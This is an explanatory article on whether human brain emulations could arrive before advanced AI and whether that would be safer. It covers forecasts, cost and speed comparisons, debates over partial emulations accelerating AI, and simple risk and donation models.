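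Kent strongly urges caution about applying such reasoning to people alive today, because claims that the members of some group are all alike could be used to dehumanise them. He suggests treating any two existing people as so different that the reasoning never applies to them. A society with copy clans would have to decide whether to give them the same protection.

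## Forecasts and strategy: whether emulations would come before advanced AI, and whether that would be safer

Choosing a good founder would matter most if emulations arrived before advanced AI, because the founder's copies could then help decide how to build that AI. Most forecasters expect AI to come first, though.

### What forecasters expect

Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025 about digital minds, which they defined as computer systems capable of subjective experience. Those surveyed included 18 researchers who study digital minds, 18 AI researchers and policy experts, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers and other academics. Respondents thought a simulated human or animal brain was more likely than current kinds of AI to be capable of consciousness, but much less likely to be the first digital mind.

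| Type of system | Could be conscious in principle (median) | Will be the first digital mind (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Brain simulation | 88% | 15% |
| Machine learning, such as language models | 70% | 50% |
| Other, such as quantum computers | 85% | 10% |
| No digital mind is ever created | – | 20% |

The 15% includes cases where emulation arrives after advanced AI. If AI built from scratch is never conscious, an emulation finished decades after AI had taken over most jobs would still be the first digital mind. Respondents' median estimate of the chance that any digital mind would exist before AGI was 27.5%. On average, they gave brain simulations about 23% of the probability they assigned to all kinds of first digital mind. If the same share applied to the 27.5%, the chance that a brain simulation will be the first digital mind and also precede AGI would be about 6%. That is probably too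 high, because many respondents expected emulation to arrive late. One pointed to the Human Brain Project, whose brain-simulation work failed to meet its ambitious goals.

Caviola and Saad recruited many of their respondents through groups that study digital minds, so the survey probably overrepresents people who think such minds are likely. The seven forecasters gave a median chance of 15% that a digital mind will exist by 2040, while the digital-minds researchers gave about 50%.

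If researchers first succeed with a fish or an insect, Schons expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s and a human one by the late 2040s. He calls these dates optimistic and says the mouse could take another ten years and the human another 20 to 50, which could delay human emulation until the end of the century. An emulation of a particular founder would take longer still. *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* cites an older forecast by Sandberg with a median of 2064.

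Estimates in this field change quickly. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years and that proofreading alone would cost at least $7 billion. Schons now sees a path to completing the whole map in about five years for $100 million. But progress has also been slower than some hoped. Byrnes (2023), in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, thought it "not crazy" to hope for a complete wiring map of a monkey's or ape's brain in the 2020s, but as of late 2026 nobody has a complete map of even a mouse's brain.

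AI has moved much faster. The evaluation group METR reported in November 2026 that public AI models succeed about half the time on software tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. AI also writes most of the leading companies' code and has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

Emulation could therefore come first only if AI progress stopped for decades, or if somebody found a far quicker way to emulate a brain.

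### From human-level AI to a human emulation

AI itself might be the quicker way to reach whole brain emulation. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* examines how soon a human emulation could follow if AGI arrived tomorrow. AI would take over the tracing, proofreading and programming, but the work would still have to wait for cells to grow and chemicals to soak into tissue.

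| Step | Time | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the rules by which neurons change | 3 to 12 months | Each batch of laboratory-grown neurons takes 1 to 3 months to mature |
| Scanning and emulating a mouse, then checking its behaviour | 2 to 4 months | Every correction takes weeks or months |
| Preparing and scanning a human brain | 2 to 4 months | The chemical preparation takes several weeks on any budget |

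Each step depends on the one before, so the times add up to 7 to 20 months. The memo describes about six months as very optimistic, even with roughly $10 billion of equipment, and more than a year as more realistic.

A project might produce an emulation in a year but need longer to trust it, because errors in its learning rules would show up only gradually. Watching five years of the emulation's life before giving it any responsibility would take another calendar year if it ran at five times human speed.

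AI would keep improving in the meantime. If the length of task it can manage kept doubling every 3.6 months, that length would grow about tenfold in a year. Emulations would also be far more expensive to run than AI. The 20,000 chips needed for one emulation could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. An AI model can write a 2,000-word document for a few cents, while an emulation that spent three hours on it at human speed would cost $120,000.

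The short schedule also removes one of emulation's attractions. 80,000 Hours (2022), a career-advice organisation, points out in its profile *Whole brain emulation* that emulations of simple animals would give society warning that human ones were coming. The public would have a decade or more between the mouse emulation and the human one on Schons's dates, but might have only a few months if AGI did the work.

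### The case for emulations first

Salamon and Shulman thought in 2011 that emulations would probably improve humanity's chances, because people already know roughly what humans want and how they behave. A government could draft laws and safeguards for emulated people before the technology existed. Preparing for an AI whose motives nobody can predict is much harder, and rivals racing to build one might neglect safety to save time.

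A lead in the race would be more useful to emulations than to human researchers, because emulations could work faster. The United States was about four years ahead of the next country to build an atomic bomb. If a project had a similar lead and enough hardware to run emulations at 1,000 times human speed, its emulated researchers would have 4,000 subjective years to work out how to build AI safely.

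The hardware estimates made since then shrink this enormously:

| Speed-up | Thinking time from a four-year lead | From a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4,000 years | 500 years |
| 100 | 400 years | 50 years |
| 5 | 20 years | 2.5 years |
| 3 | 12 years | 1.5 years |

At a speed-up of 5, the most that present chips might allow, each copy could do 20 years of work in four. The 20 copies that could run on 1% of the world's AI chips would together do 400 person-years of work in that time, as much as 100 ordinary researchers could. The researchers would cost about $160 million at $200 an hour, while the copies would cost $28 billion. The copies' one real advantage would be that each could spend 20 years building on its own results. That might matter for a deep mathematical problem, but it is a much smaller benefit than the one Salamon described.

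The lead also helps only against rivals who need emulations. A competitor building AI from scratch would continue working, and the founder's copies would have to use their lead before that competitor finished.

Salamon gave another reason to want fast researchers. As computers get faster, AI experiments become harder for people to follow, but emulations would speed up along with the computers. This would help less than she hoped, because emulations depend heavily on memory speed, which has improved much more slowly than peak computing speed. An AI that made better use of the extra computing power would still speed up more than the emulations.

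Andregg makes a more personal case for Eon's work, arguing that a successful upload "should feel like you" and would be aligned because it would have your values, memories, relationships and moral intuitions. If the copy is faithful, this is true almost by definition. But an emulation aligned with you may threaten your neighbour, and when each scan costs billions of dollars, very few people would have one of their own to speak for them. Andregg also expects uploads to keep up with AI because transistors are a billion times faster than neurons. However, each chip in an emulation has to simulate about four million neurons and their synapses, which uses up nearly all of that advantage.

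Even a faithful emulation might be no more trustworthy than an AI. 80,000 Hours suggests that emulations could be easier to understand, since people have so much experience of one another. The memo argues the reverse, because developers can see far more of what happens inside a language model than inside a person, and will have tested it far more. However, operators could inspect every neuron of an emulation too, so developers would not have better access to a language model.

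By the time anyone scans a person, researchers will have studied the insides of AI models for decades, but they will have had no practice studying the insides of a running human emulation.

### Partial emulations on the way

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a 2026 article, accepts that a true human emulation might help humanity survive the arrival of AI, but objects that researchers would first have to produce partial brain emulations. A partial brain emulation is software or knowledge that reproduces some of what makes a brain intelligent without reproducing a whole person. It needn't talk or resemble a mind. For example, a model that accurately predicted how one neuron changes over several days would count.

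Researchers can reach the brain's surface more easily than its depths, and can measure fast electrical signals more easily than slow changes in a cell's genes. They will therefore be able to copy some of the brain's abilities long before they can copy a person's character. AI developers could take the parts that work, enlarge them and train them like any other AI. For instance, a mouse emulation would include a working mouse cortex, and somebody could build a much larger cortex on the same plan.

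On this view, solving between 5% and 95% of the problem is harmful, and only solving nearly all of it helps. Most projects that make progress will stop within the harmful range.

Machine learning makes the problem worse. Nobody can measure everything about a living human neuron, so researchers will be tempted to let a training algorithm adjust the missing parts until the model performs well. The BAAIWorm team did this on a small scale. But many different settings can make a model perform well, and most of them differ from the brain's. A human emulation built this way might behave like the person it was copied from for 30 seconds, then grow stranger as its invented learning rules took effect. It would be a capable AI with some human parts, and the argument that it is safe because it is human would no longer apply.

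The article discusses several ways to avoid this. A project could keep its work secret until it succeeded, though the article describes this as implausible for so large an effort. It could copy brains without trying to understand them, but tools that can copy a whole brain can also copy a piece of cortex. Or it could leave out plasticity, so that AI developers gained no knowledge of how brains learn, but the resulting emulation would stay accurate for perhaps a minute and be about as useful as a language model.

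An emulation that stayed accurate for longer might be of some use if it were reset often. In the online discussion, the article's author guesses that large teams of short-lived copies might just get humanity past the danger from AI if each copy stayed accurate for five to ten hours, and probably could if each lasted a month. But researchers would need the rules of plasticity to extend that accuracy from a minute to a month, and the author fears AI developers would take those rules.

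So far, there is little historical evidence for the fear that emulation research would speed up AI. The author has the impression that few ideas have passed from brain research to AI, and suggests this is because neuroscience hasn't yet advanced far enough to have many worth taking. The memo estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring AGI forward by only about a day. But some people are looking for ideas in the brain that AI could use. The article mentions a company called Flourish, which has $500 million and wants to find the brain's core algorithm, and Andregg lists discovering evolution's "intelligence algorithms" among the uses of emulation.

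One participant in the discussion objected that AI companies are advancing so fast that they don't need help from neuroscience. The author replied that emulations could still make a decisive difference only if human brains have some ability that AI lacks, and that researchers would put that ability into a computer before they finished the emulation. If brains have no such ability, the author saw little reason to hurry. This is a good answer to anyone who wants emulations for their intelligence, but it is less effective against someone who wants them for their motives, since a brain could be worth copying because it cares about people even if AI were already cleverer.

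### Would a map of human drives help?

Byrnes, who studies AI risk and neuroscience, hopes to learn about those motives without emulating anyone. He supports connectomics, the mapping of connections between neurons, and divides the brain by what such a map would reveal. The cortex, the cerebellum and a few other regions run large learning algorithms. The hypothalamus and brainstem do other jobs, including producing the innate drives behind hunger and, he believes, compassion.

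Byrnes wants researchers to understand the drives before the learning algorithms, because otherwise developers will be able to build a powerful brain-like AI but won't know how to make it care about anyone. He thinks neuroscience is heading the wrong way, because nearly all the researchers with a talent for algorithms study the cortex.

He thinks a wiring map would help correct this. A map of the cortex mostly records what one animal has learned, much as the numbers inside a trained AI do, and shows little about how the learning happened. Thousands of papers already describe how the cortex is organised. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds or thousands of small circuits, each with its own job, so a map of them would show researchers many things nobody has looked at. Byrnes estimates in the later discussion that there are a few thousand groups of neurons to study and that scientists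 characterise about ten a year. At that rate, 3,000 groups would take 300 years.

Byrnes largely agrees with the 2026 article about projects that aim at a complete human emulation. He disagrees with its author only about connectomics, and even there the author accepts that mapping might turn out to be helpful. But a map of a whole brain includes the cortex. The author is also wary because AI safety researchers have often accepted slightly faster AI progress in exchange for a large gain in safety, and the gain has often failed to appear. Funders couldn't tell the good trades from the bad ones in advance. Byrnes replied that this is a reason to examine each proposal sceptically, not to reject them all.

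They also disagree about when AGI will arrive. The author thinks it is more likely than not over 20 years away and that treaties and social pressure could delay it considerably, and so considers speeding it up even slightly a serious loss. Byrnes thinks it will more likely come sooner. He expects that somebody will eventually build it whatever happens, so he thinks slow projects like mapping a human connectome should begin now.

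Brain maps could also shorten the time between AI and emulation. Byrnes expects that anyone who understands the brain well enough to emulate it will already understand it well enough to build brain-like AI. If complete maps of human brains existed by then, emulation might follow soon after. He lists reasons it could still take years longer, for instance if memories depend on something the maps leave out.

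### Two dangerous transitions

Emulations that arrived first would still leave humanity facing Bostrom's second transition, the later arrival of AI. If *E* is the risk of catastrophe from emulations and *S* is the risk from AI afterwards, the total risk is

*E* + *S* − *E* × *S*

Developing emulations first is safer only if this total is lower than the risk of going straight to AI. The percentages in the table are illustrative, including the assumed 5% risk from emulations themselves.

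| Risk of going straight to AI | Emulation first is safer if it cuts the later AI risk below |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3% |
| 20% | 15.8% |
| 50% | 47.4% |

Someone who puts the risk from AI at 10% should want emulations first only if they would cut that risk by nearly half, while for someone who puts it at 50%, cutting it by about a twentieth is enough. This explains why *Superintelligence 27* lists pessimism about whether people can learn to control AI among the reasons to promote emulation.

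An attempt to build emulations first could also fail and produce neuromorphic AI, which borrows ideas from the brain without copying a person. 80,000 Hours reports Bostrom's view that neuromorphic AI is less safe than other AI. Suppose going straight to AI carries a 20% risk, and a failed attempt leads to neuromorphic AI with a 22% risk. Suppose also that a successful attempt carries a 5% risk from emulations and, if that is avoided, a 10% risk from the AI that follows, for a total of 14.5%. The attempt would then reduce the overall risk only if its chance of success were above about 27%. With a 5% chance of success, it would raise the overall risk to 21.6%.

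Salamon and Shulman saw this difficulty in 2011. Faster hardware, better brain imaging and better computational neuroscience would all bring both emulation and brain-like AI closer. Salamon said she was least certain whether anyone could make emulation come first, and recommended only that people investigate the question.

### What money could buy

The memo estimates what a donor would achieve by giving $100 million to emulation research before AGI arrives. It starts with a guess at how many months the field's work would save once AGI took over the research, then credits the donor with a share of those months in proportion to the donation.

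| AGI arrives in | Time saved by the whole field | Donor's share | Time saved by the donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.5 months | 50% | 8 days |
| 5 years | 1 month | 30% | 9 days |
| 10 years | 2 months | 15% | 9 days |
| 20 years | 3 months | 3% | 3 days |

The savings are small because AGI would redo most of the work better. Even a billion dollars would save only about two weeks.

Nine days would hardly ever matter. If AI development continues freely, AI will outclass emulations before they arrive. If the world halts it permanently, emulations will come eventually anyway. Speed matters only if a halt, or moratorium, collapses just before the emulations are ready. Suppose the moratorium has a constant chance *h* of collapsing each month, the emulations take *T* months to build, and the donor saves *D* months. The chance that those *D* months make the difference is about

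*D* × *h* × exp(−*hT*)

This is largest when *h* is 1/*T*. With *T* at 12 and *D* at 0.3, the maximum is 0.9%. The memo reduces that to 0.3% because the timing is unlikely to be ideal. It then assumes a 10% chance that emulations are useful at all, a 10% chance of a moratorium in that case, and a reduction of ten percentage points in the risk of catastrophe if the emulations arrive in time. The product of these four figures is the donor's estimated reduction in risk, about three in a million.

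Every figure in this chain is a guess, and the 12 months is especially doubtful. It assumes an AI good enough to do the neuroscience, so the moratorium would have to begin after such an AI existed but before a dangerous one did. If the moratorium began earlier, people would have to do the work. If emulation then took 20 years and early funding saved two of them, the same formula would give a chance of up to 3.7%, four times the memo's best case. Early funding looks better in that scenario, although saving two years would cost far more than $100 million.

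An early moratorium would also make the article's objection hardest to answer, because emulation researchers would be studying how brains produce intelligence while the law forbade everyone else to build it. Anything they published would help people who wanted to break the law. The ban's wording would matter too. Caviola and Saad's respondents leaned slightly in favour of a moratorium on creating digital minds until 2040, but such a ban would presumably cover human emulations, and so block the projects that a ban on advanced AI was meant to give time to.

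### Disputes about facts and disputes about strategy

Researchers could settle some of these disagreements by experiment. To test Byrnes's claim about drives, they could map a mouse's hypothalamus, predict from the wiring which neurons make the mouse care for its young, and switch those neurons on, much as Shiu's team tested predictions about feeding in flies. Whether a person could be emulated within a year of AGI depends on how many measurements of plasticity the work requires, and studies of small animals would narrow that down.

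Whether partial emulations would speed up AI is also a factual question, but testing it is risky. The clearest evidence would be an AI company building a much better system from a piece of emulated cortex, and by then the harm would be done. People who agree on how likely this is can therefore still disagree about whether to run the experiment.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. Byrnes and the article's author could agree that a human connectome would bring AI forward by a month and make it slightly safer, and still disagree about whether the added safety was worth the lost month. Their answers would depend on how they think people would use that month, and on how much they trust researchers who say their own work is worth the risk.

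It also depends on whose interests count. *Superintelligence 27* notes that people who care mainly about those alive today have a reason to favour speed, since many of them will die waiting for the benefits of superintelligence. Someone who gives equal weight to future generations would accept a much longer delay for a small improvement in safety.

The memo's 10% chance of a moratorium is a reasonable guess for a donor who cannot influence governments. But a government deciding whether to propose a moratorium can't treat its own decision as a matter of chance, and it would also have to ask whether emulations were the best use of the time gained.
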